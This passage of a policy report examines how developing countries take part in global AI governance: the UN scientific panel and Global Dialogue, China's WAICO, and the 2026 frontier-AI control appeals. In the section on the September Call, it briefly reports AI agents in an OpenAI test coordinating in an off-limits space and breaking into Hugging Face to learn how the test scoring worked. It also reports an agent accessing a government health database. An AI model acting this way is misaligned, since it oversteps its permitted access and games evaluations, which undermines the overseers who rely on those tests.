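- tests of AI in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in incident reports
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, beginning with effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

These were plans, and the network had no test results to present at its launch. The work on buying AI looks especially useful, because a ministry that cannot regulate a foreign developer can still refuse to buy a product that fails a test in the local language. A company would find it harder to ignore several ministries using the same test. The language tests should come first, because the buying guidance will be little use without them.

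Compared with the governments' network, this one has members who are closer to the clinics, schools and farms where failures happen and who can criticise their own governments. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub described how farming tools with male voices might increase violence against women in very unequal households. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but local researchers are well placed to find out. However, the network has no official authority, and companies do not have to let it test unreleased models.

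The idea also has support in government. Abhishek Singh of India's AI programme helped to develop it and wants the network to support the companies' promise to test in more languages. Outsiders could then check the results, which could give the promise some force. However, the network would need to stay independent, because India is also promoting its own AI industry.

Balaraman Ravindran, of the Madras institute, worried that several safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, China and the UN, and asked them to coordinate. He had good reason to worry, because they would probably all invite the same few African specialists.

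### Which countries are absent, and why

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted which countries took part in seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

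The figure is now out of date. Nearly 30 of the 118 countries have signed the New Delhi declaration, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Morocco and Tanzania, so counting the declaration would leave roughly 90 outside. The original count also depended on leaving out the UN. All 193 states then in UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. People from more than 170 countries came to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

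These counts don't measure influence. A country that signed the New Delhi text by email four days after the summit counts as much as India, which wrote it. Countries can also help negotiate an agreement without signing it. Okolo and Raji note that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Those five countries had more chance to shape that treaty than most signatories had to shape the New Delhi declaration.

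Shortages of money and staff are part of the problem. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Devex that people with "the time and the resources" had dominated earlier work on standards. The openness of the New Delhi summit did not entirely solve the problem. Some speakers missed their own panels because of queues and traffic, and many delegates said the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels.

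How far away a summit is and what it covers also seem to affect whether governments take part. When Rwanda hosted an African AI summit in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the declaration, about four times as many African states as signed in New Delhi. The declaration was about Africa's own development and came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund, so governments had more to gain from it. It was also easier to agree on than rules for frontier developers would be. Still, the level of support suggests that many governments will take part when a neighbour hosts and the agenda suits them, which would be surprising if a shortage of officials were the only obstacle.

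Okolo and Raji propose paying for travel and local research, rotating the leadership of forums as the G20 does, and creating regional working groups that can make real decisions. They also want centres of policy expertise in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. Travel money is the simplest of these proposals, but it mainly helps people attend the final meeting. A paid adviser who reads drafts of a summit declaration months earlier would probably help more.

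Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The Swiss government wants one of the main subjects to be everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Geneva is a practical location for poorer countries because most of them already have diplomats there for the UN. The Swiss could use this by sending those missions a first draft in early 2027, while governments can still change it.

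## The United Nations process and the China-led organisation

All 193 member states have a seat and one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, and no host decides which governments may attend. Dominica, with fewer than 100,000 people, has the same vote as India. The Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, and both started work in 2026. In July 2026 China founded a separate organisation, based in Shanghai, that any state may apply to join.

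### Votes, blocs and agendas

A small country has little influence in the UN General Assembly unless others vote with it. The Group of 77 makes up over two-thirds of the Assembly, so it could pass any resolution if all its members voted together. The Assembly often adopts AI resolutions without a vote, but a rich country that refuses to compromise knows it could lose if a vote were held.

The group also saves its members work, because once they settle a common position, one delegate can negotiate for all of them. But that position covers only what every member will accept. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the group's statement to the UN's AI meeting in July 2026. Uruguay, a member of the group, referred to human rights law in its own statement.

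Developing countries also have more control over the agenda at the UN. Development is one of the UN's main purposes, so a minister can bring up electricity, training and finance in a debate on AI without seeming to change the subject.

### The two resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first two general resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led one and China the other, and both resolutions cover only non-military AI.

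| | Led by the United States | Led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development | Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Sponsors | More than 120 states, including China | More than 140 states |
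| Safety | Find and reduce risks before deployment, let users and outsiders report faults, stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Supports safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but is mainly about capacity |
| Development | Help developing countries gain access and skills | Training, infrastructure, and technology transfer on terms both sides accept |
| Trade | No comparable demand | A "non-discriminatory business environment" |

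The United States and China each combined something they wanted with something developing countries wanted. The United States wanted its approach to testing and human rights in a UN text, and it put sustainable development in the title. China offered help with capacity, and the clause on business suited China because it objects to American export controls. That clause also appealed to countries that want to buy technology from the cheapest seller.

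Developing countries did not have to choose between the two resolutions. By the lowest counts, one had 120 sponsors and the other 140, out of 193 UN members, so at least 67 countries sponsored both. The United States also supported the Chinese resolution. The 2024 sponsorships therefore give no sign that governments saw capacity-building as a substitute for safety. But sponsoring committed governments to little, since neither resolution provided any money or required companies to test anything.

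### The scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. It has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The consensus had broken by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and two countries abstaining. The United States could have blocked a decision like this in the Security Council, but in the Assembly it was outvoted. The other 72 members, more than a third of the total, did not use their equal vote.

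Like the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, the panel summarises evidence for governments but does not tell them which policies to adopt. It is most useful to governments that cannot afford their own experts, because a health ministry in Togo can read the same assessment as one in France. The panel has published findings on loss of control and on how poorly models work in many languages. It cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model, so it depends on published research and what developers choose to share.

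Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that the panel had found practical ways to narrow the gap between countries, but that each would need sustained investment in governments' ability to "shape, evaluate, and deploy AI" (the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026)).

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is nearly twice the number of countries that have signed the New Delhi summit declaration. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue, and Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two small countries as an effort to move attention away from the Western nations that usually dominate such meetings.

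UN secretary-general António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined an AI discussion. This cannot be literally true, because every UN member had a seat in the Assembly that adopted the 2024 resolutions. The figure makes more sense if it refers to international forums outside the UN, since it is close to the 118 countries that a UN advisory body had found absent from seven such initiatives in 2024. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, said many governments were "eager to finally have a say".

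The 163 delegations had little time to speak at the two-day meeting. If each had spoken for three minutes, their speeches would have taken more than eight hours, not counting those by companies, universities and charities. More than 1,500 written submissions partly made up for this.

Safety moved down the agenda as the meeting approached. The Assembly's mandate begins with safe and trustworthy AI and then turns to gaps in capacity, in the summary given by Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In the themes proposed on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website, the opportunities and wider effects of AI came first, digital divides second and safe AI third. After the meeting, the co-chairs listed four areas in which they saw views converging, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

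1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Countries remain divided by infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and closing the gaps will take sustained investment.
3. Human rights need protection at every stage of AI's development and use, and children especially need protection from harm.
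4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work on it together.

The first two of the four areas include capacity-building, but none is dedicated to safety. Risk comes up as a condition in the first area and as harm to children in the third. None of the areas mentions testing frontier models.

The co-chairs were listing points of agreement, so their list would leave out a subject that many delegations thought urgent but disagreed about. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, said the balance between risks and opportunities had been "a huge issue" since the consultations began, which suggests disagreement. But EJIL: Talk! found that the statements offered very little on where governments should work to stop AI from threatening peace or security, so some delegations may not have given severe risks much thought. Either way, delegations found it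 much easier to agree on help with capacity.

The South Centre put development first more openly, calling AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Its seven priorities began with control over national data and with finance for infrastructure. The last was a real role for developing countries in setting standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation. The South Centre also wanted these countries to have institutions that can test AI systems, so it treats safety testing as one of the abilities that development should fund.

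Another of its priorities is for national AI rules to work together without being uniform, so that each country can try its own approach. This could cause more difficulty because, although it is compatible with countries accepting one another's test results, it is less compatible with a single worldwide limit on dangerous models.

### Whether talking changes anything

The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, which governments did not negotiate and need not follow. The South Centre asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" instead of declarations. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the UN as lost in "meaningless (but highly paid) discussions".

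The meeting did not change what any AI company has to do, partly because the Assembly had asked for discussion and an exchange of experience. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies a deeper problem, which a longer meeting would not solve. The UN's legitimacy comes from including everyone, but the more countries take part, the harder it is to agree on anything beyond the minimum.

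The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on the main areas of AI governance. Child protection is a promising subject because it stood out in the first meeting and few governments would oppose it. EJIL: Talk! suggests that access to technology, together with the ability to govern how people use it, could produce real commitments. A standard form for reporting AI failures would also be realistic. Mandatory testing of frontier models seems out of reach there while the United States rejects global AI governance.

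### The World AI Cooperation Organization

According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the founding ceremony a year later. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO.

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists six founders by name besides China, plus another ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, for a total of 29. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

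| Region | Founders on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ten countries, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | China and twelve others, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

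Magliveras also lists Kenya and South Africa as founders, but their membership is less certain than that of the countries in the table. The official announcement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), names only six of the 29, so it does not settle the question. By November, China counted 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

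Signing does not make a country a full member. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, and China became the first on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). WAICO then had a headquarters city and many signatories, but needed two more ratifications to exist legally.

According to Magliveras, who goes through the agreement article by article, WAICO has four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to create fair conditions for its development, to widen access to it, and to jointly address its risks while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. Safety is part of WAICO's official purpose, although it is listed last.

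The agreement is less specific about how WAICO would make AI safer. WAICO's functions are to match members' supply and demand, build capacity, coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, support open-source development, promote global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organisations. It could write safety standards as part of its work on rules and technical standards, but its functions do not include testing models, collecting reports of failures or inspecting developers. They also cover only civilian AI. A Chinese company that released a dangerous model would not break any WAICO rule published so far.

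### Voting and money

All members will sit on WAICO's Council, which makes the decisions. A meeting needs at least two-thirds of them present, and they must try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a meeting would need at least 26, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes would be enough.

China has no veto under these rules. In a full meeting of 38, any 13 members could block a proposal, so China would need 12 allies to block one. That is unusually equal for an organisation that one large power designed, and a small country would have more formal influence there than at an AI summit.

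Magliveras worries about the early period, when WAICO could have only three members. Two of them could hold a meeting and decide for the whole organisation, and if one of the two abstained, the other could decide alone. The first members might set the budget rules and appoint the staff before most signatories have a vote, so countries that care about the rules should ratify early.

Members will pay yearly contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's classes, which include a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn income from projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort WAICO's aims. How well this protects small members depends on who provides the money. If China and Chinese companies paid for most projects, they could have a large influence on which ones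 went ahead, even with one vote on the Council.

### Access, training and dependence

WAICO has a fairly clear appeal for developing economies. China offers them an equal vote and help with technology. By contrast, the network of safety institutes has one developing economy among its ten members, and American rules now require licences for chip exports to Brazil and Indonesia, both WAICO founders. In November, China's foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

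The help announced so far is modest. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided them equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get around eight a year. That would matter to a ministry with only two trained officials, but it would do little for a country as large as Indonesia. China made the promise itself rather than through WAICO, so a country may not have to join the organisation to benefit.

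China cannot easily offer large amounts of computing power either, because its own companies are short of advanced chips. Its best offer is free open-weight models and the skills to adapt them.

The main worry is that members will come to depend on China. WAICO is supposed to match supply with demand, and China is by far the largest AI supplier among its known members, so many matches would probably pair a Chinese seller with a foreign buyer. Chinese models also avoid some political subjects or follow the official line on them, and a school system that used one would import those limits unless local engineers retrained the model. Both China and the United States are looking for customers. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's view that leaves this out and says the world can choose between an open, inclusive path led by China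 and an American one of export controls and exclusive groups.

Countries become dependent through contracts for data centres, cloud services and software that are expensive to replace. Joining WAICO creates little dependence by itself, because the published terms do not oblige members to buy anything and a member can leave with a year's notice. Brazil is already deepening its ties with China in cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). It could sign such contracts without WAICO, and could use a Chinese offer to get better terms from an American supplier, which is harder for a small country with one data centre.

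### The countries that stayed out

India is the most important absentee, and according to Outlook Business's *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*, it decided not to join. India has a disputed border with China, has banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps since 2020, and hosted its own AI summit five months before the ceremony in Shanghai. It also wants to lead the Global South, which would be harder inside an organisation based in China. Its absence is therefore weak evidence of its views on AI safety or international cooperation.

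Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela appear to have been the only Latin American founders, which leaves out Mexico, Argentina and Colombia. Argentina probably stayed out because its president opposes most regulation and is close to the United States. Only 13 African countries, about a quarter of the continent's states, had signed by the end of July, whereas 49 African Union members endorsed the declaration at Rwanda's AI summit in 2025. Governments can join later, so some may be waiting to see what WAICO does.

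Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence made it easier for governments to sign without seeming to abandon the UN. But WAICO is outside the UN system, and its 38 signatories are only about a fifth of UN members.

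### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means taking a proposal to whichever of several bodies dealing with the same subject is most likely to give the result you want. A government can also do it by founding a new body. WAICO gives China and its partners somewhere to write AI standards without the United States. The United States did something similar when it worked on AI testing with a small group of mostly rich countries.

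Forum shopping can make rules stricter as well as weaker, as it did for intellectual property. In the 1980s developing countries resisted stronger patent rules in the UN's intellectual property agency. The United States and its allies moved the subject into trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return, and secured a binding agreement that took effect in 1995. Developing countries then raised concerns about the cost of medicines in health and human rights bodies, and in 2001 they won a declaration from trade ministers that supported their right to protect public health. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer called such moves "regime shifting".

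AI differs because there is no binding worldwide safety rule to escape, so WAICO's members have not left a strict system for a lax one. Many also take part in other international processes. Indonesia signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm before it joined WAICO, and Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the September appeal for mandatory testing. So far, WAICO seems to have added to these countries' commitments without replacing any.

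The damage could come later if the two bodies set competing tests. Suppose the institutes' network recommended delaying the release of any model that gave useful help with biological weapons, while WAICO's standard covered only privacy and reliability. A developer whose model failed the first test could show customers that it had passed the second, and a ministry without its own experts might not know the difference. Recognising each other's tests would prevent this only if both bodies agreed on a minimum standard for the most dangerous abilities.

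WAICO's Council is also one more forum for small foreign ministries to follow. Large countries can send different people to each forum and pick the most useful one, so forum shopping favours them even when every forum gives its members equal formal status.

A report by Zeng and colleagues, written mostly at Chinese institutions, warned that AI governance was becoming fragmented and recommended a system centred on the UN. In its founding agreement, WAICO promises to work towards convergence with the UN process, which it can do at the New York Dialogue in May 2027. If WAICO's members bring a joint proposal on testing or incident reports, other countries can negotiate over it. If they refuse to discuss safety standards in New York because they are writing their own in Shanghai, there will be much stronger evidence that forum shopping weakens common norms.

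## Why some developing countries sign appeals to control frontier AI and others do not

Kazakhstan helped found the China-led organisation in July 2026, and in September its president signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which appeals for mandatory testing. Brazil and Indonesia also helped found the organisation but were not among the Call's first signatories. Kazakhstan's signature suggests that putting development first does not have to mean rejecting safety norms.

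Governments had two more chances to support such norms that autumn: the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November, and a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call during the UN General Assembly. It followed a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), OpenAI had been testing its AI agents' cybersecurity skills when about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages in an off-limits space. About 700 took part in the break-in, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

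The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
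3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The first demand is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests because it is a request to companies. Only governments can make testing compulsory, and the Call does not ask any government to pass a law. The institution would have a much larger effect because it could help check what developers do, but the Call only asks UN members to "explore" it.

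The Call also says that tighter oversight must not leave some countries with less access to AI's benefits than others. This partly addresses Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping, and the second demand would help countries that cannot test models themselves. But the Call promises no chips, money or technology, and does not say how anyone would notice if the gap in access widened.

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Two signed for Finland. Five of the countries are developing economies: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. None is low-income.

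These numbers give some support to the idea that developing countries are less willing to sign. About 4% of the UN's roughly 130 developing economies signed at the launch, compared with 23% of its roughly 65 high-income members.

Part of the difference probably comes from who organised the Call. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states signed, including Finland and Norway themselves. Excluding those eight, the share of high-income countries that signed falls to about 16%, still four times the share of developing economies. Most high-income countries did not sign at the launch either.

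The number of countries rose to 26 by 25 September (Perspektif), about 30 by early November (Teraz.sk, *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI*, 2026) and 32 by 20 November (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). France was one of the twelve that joined after the launch, and a developing country missing from the launch list may also have joined later.

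*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. That week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. Few people would conclude that Britain rejects AI safety because it did not sign, and the same caution applies to India's or Brazil's absence.

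### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the launch, France chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the subject was a matter for the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the Call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

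UN secretary-general António Guterres warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). White House adviser Michael Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, though it had also made a narrow deal with the United States on AI incidents.

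Neither the United States nor China signed the Call at its launch, so developing countries were not choosing between an American text and a Chinese one, as they might have been with the two UN resolutions of 2024. Kenya could sign without siding with either power, and Nigeria's absence does not mean it sided with one.

### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November, mostly by video. France published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Netherlands published it as a declaration. It has three main commitments.

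The first is a common framework for testing frontier models, especially for loss of control and for whether they can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to build a public collection of testing tools. A health ministry with no testers of its own could use the results and tools for free.

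The second deals with responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks and to keep ways to shut models down, including during training. They also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Under the text, efforts against abliteration should preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which matters to countries that rely on free models.

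Under the third commitment, governments and companies would share warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promised confidential channels for employees who report dangers.

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, was the only developing economy on the list. None of the five developing economies that had signed the Call in September was on it. The number of governments rose to 17 by 20 November, so some of those five may have signed by then.

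The Paris Call offers poorer countries less than the September text did. It says advanced AI should be "widely available to all" and test results should be accessible in different regions, but it doesn't mention the gap between rich and poor countries. This may have made it less attractive to poorer countries. France may also have invited different governments. Nine signatories are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

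OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text has little force. It sets no shared limit on risk, so a company could find a dangerous ability in its model, disclose it as promised and release the model anyway. The promise to support outside testing also applies only "where appropriate", whereas the September Call asked for that support without the condition.

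Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. If the European Union imposed this condition, most large developers would probably comply. It would also apply to a Kenyan or Brazilian company selling in Europe, whose government may not have helped write the principles. Exempting companies that do not build frontier models would mostly solve this problem.

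### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown summit. Barbados is a high-income country, but with fewer than 300,000 people it has much the same trouble influencing AI companies as a small developing economy does. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

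The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite the title, its main request was for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

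Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. Her argument is hard to describe as a choice between development and safety. For example, a laboratory that tests medical chatbots in Caribbean creoles would count as development spending and would also make patients safer.

The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so the Call to Action is poor evidence of what any particular government accepts. It does show that a safety summit in the Caribbean could focus mostly on capacity and still address frontier models, which the New Delhi declaration had dropped.

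Guterres also asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). allAfrica (2026) gives its proposed contents:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
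- support so that every country can apply the framework

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. India could probably accept such a framework more easily than independent oversight of its own companies' models. The proposal can please almost everyone as long as the oversight remains vague.

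Poorer countries would need a lot of support to make the framework useful, because an alert from an incident-reporting system does little good in a country where nobody has the job of acting on it. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

### A buyer's right to shut off a model

In the Paris Call, developers promised to be able to shut down their own models. Mottley demands that buyers be able to shut them down too.

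For a closed model that runs in a foreign data centre, a government could require in its contract that the supplier stop the service within, say, an hour of an official request. The government could also order local internet providers to block the model, but some of the country's software might still reach it through servers abroad. With an open-weight model, officials would have to find and switch off every machine running a copy.

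None of this would stop an attack from a model that nobody in Barbados had bought. In the example put to Mottley, an AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and the agent could be working for a customer anywhere. Barbados would then need the developer to act quickly and pay for the damage. The Paris Call says laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but it creates no right to compensation.

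A large developer could refuse Barbados's terms and lose little revenue. It would lose more by refusing if Caribbean governments bought AI services together, or if the UN framework included a standard shutdown clause. Barbados's demand is still important evidence against the claim that developing countries reject safety rules, because a small state that wants more AI is also asking for stricter terms than the companies accepted in Paris.

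### Ten developing economies compared

The table compares the five developing economies that signed the Call at its launch with five that did not. "Unclear" means accounts of the China-led organisation's founders conflict or are incomplete.

| Country | Income group | Stated priorities | Signed the Call at launch | Founded the China-led organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Upper-middle | Digital public services and a larger AI industry | Yes | Yes |
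| Kenya | Lower-middle | Growth, jobs, less foreign control of data | Yes | Unclear |
| Moldova | Upper-middle | Joining the European Union and adopting its rules | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | Processing minerals at home, a stake in AI rules | Yes | Unclear |
| Türkiye | Upper-middle | A UN convention on AI | Yes | Unclear |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | Regulating large platforms, its own computing and models | No | Yes |
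| India | Lower-middle | National control over AI models | No | No |
| Indonesia | Upper-middle | Growth, flexible regional guidelines | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | A trillion-dollar economy, broadband, start-ups | No | Unclear |
| Pakistan | Lower-middle | Human limits on AI without exclusion | No | Yes |

Kazakhstan joined the China-led organisation and signed the Call, while India did neither, so membership alone does not determine whether a country signs. Four of the five signatories are upper-middle-income countries, compared with two of the five that did not sign, but Kenya signed even though it is poorer than Brazil and Indonesia, which did not.

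The countries that stayed out of the Call had more often supported earlier safety texts than the countries that signed it. Of the five that stayed out, all except Pakistan had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. India, Indonesia and Nigeria had also signed the Seoul statement, which warned that frontier AI could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Of the five signatories, only Kenya and Türkiye had signed those texts.

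Rich countries' support was also inconsistent. Of the 18 high-income countries that signed at Bletchley, eight signed the Call at its launch, compared with two of the ten developing economies. If two more developing economies had signed, the shares would have been nearly equal.

### What might distinguish the signatories

The most important factor may be whether the organisers asked a government to sign. Finland and Norway have not published a list of the leaders they approached. A government that first heard of the Call on 21 September could not have been a launch signatory, even if it fully agreed. The six countries that joined in the next four days may have needed only an invitation or a little more time. We can infer something about Brazil's policy from its absence if it received the text in August and declined, but almost nothing if nobody asked it to sign.

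Alliances probably matter too. Moldova wants to join the European Union, whose Commission president signed, and has to adopt EU law anyway. Türkiye belongs to NATO with ten of the other 19 countries that signed. But South Africa and the United Arab Emirates also signed, and they belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, China, India and Russia. Kazakhstan tries to stay on good terms with China, Russia and the West, and signing texts from more than one side suits that policy.

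A leader's personal interest can be enough to secure a signature. The presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova and South Africa all signed the Call themselves. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, used to run the UN's Geneva office, and Kenya's president, William Ruto, has a special envoy for technology who can deal with such requests. Leaders can evidently sign without a working AI policy at home, as South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed five months after his government published a draft AI policy that it soon withdrew.

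Iluobe and Selvan graded African governments' national strategies before the Call existed, so their study allows a small test of whether those strategies explain who signed. All the strategies heavily emphasize development, so this emphasis cannot explain why Kenya and South Africa signed while Ghana and Zambia did not. The safety grades don't explain the pattern either, since Morocco and Nigeria had the highest grades and neither signed at the launch.

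Leaders' speeches fit the pattern of signatures better. Of the ten countries whose speeches the study graded, three (Kenya, Morocco and South Africa) were "governance advocates", which put more weight on ethics and regulation. Two of these three signed, and none of the other seven did. If two of the ten had signed at random, both would have been governance advocates about one time in 15. This is suggestive, but it would not be surprising to find a match this close by chance after testing several possible explanations.

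The promise about access may explain why any developing country signed at all, but it cannot by itself explain the differences between countries, because every government could read the same text. Some governments may have trusted the promise more than others. Kenya had already worked with the safety institutes' network and had some experience of how rich countries treat a poorer partner, while Pakistan needs American permission to buy advanced chips and has more reason to doubt the promise. But Kazakhstan is under similar chip restrictions, and it signed.

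India and Brazil may not have signed because they hope to build powerful models and want to avoid a new inspection body. But other countries that build models did sign. The United Arab Emirates signed at the launch, and France, the home of Mistral, joined two days later.

### How much a signature proves

Some governments that put development first still support safety norms. Kenya and South Africa both put economic growth at the centre of their AI strategies, and both supported testing before release and an international institution. The launch figures are consistent with such governments being less likely to sign, but they do not show that their priorities are the reason, because rich countries were also closer to the organisers and had larger foreign ministries.

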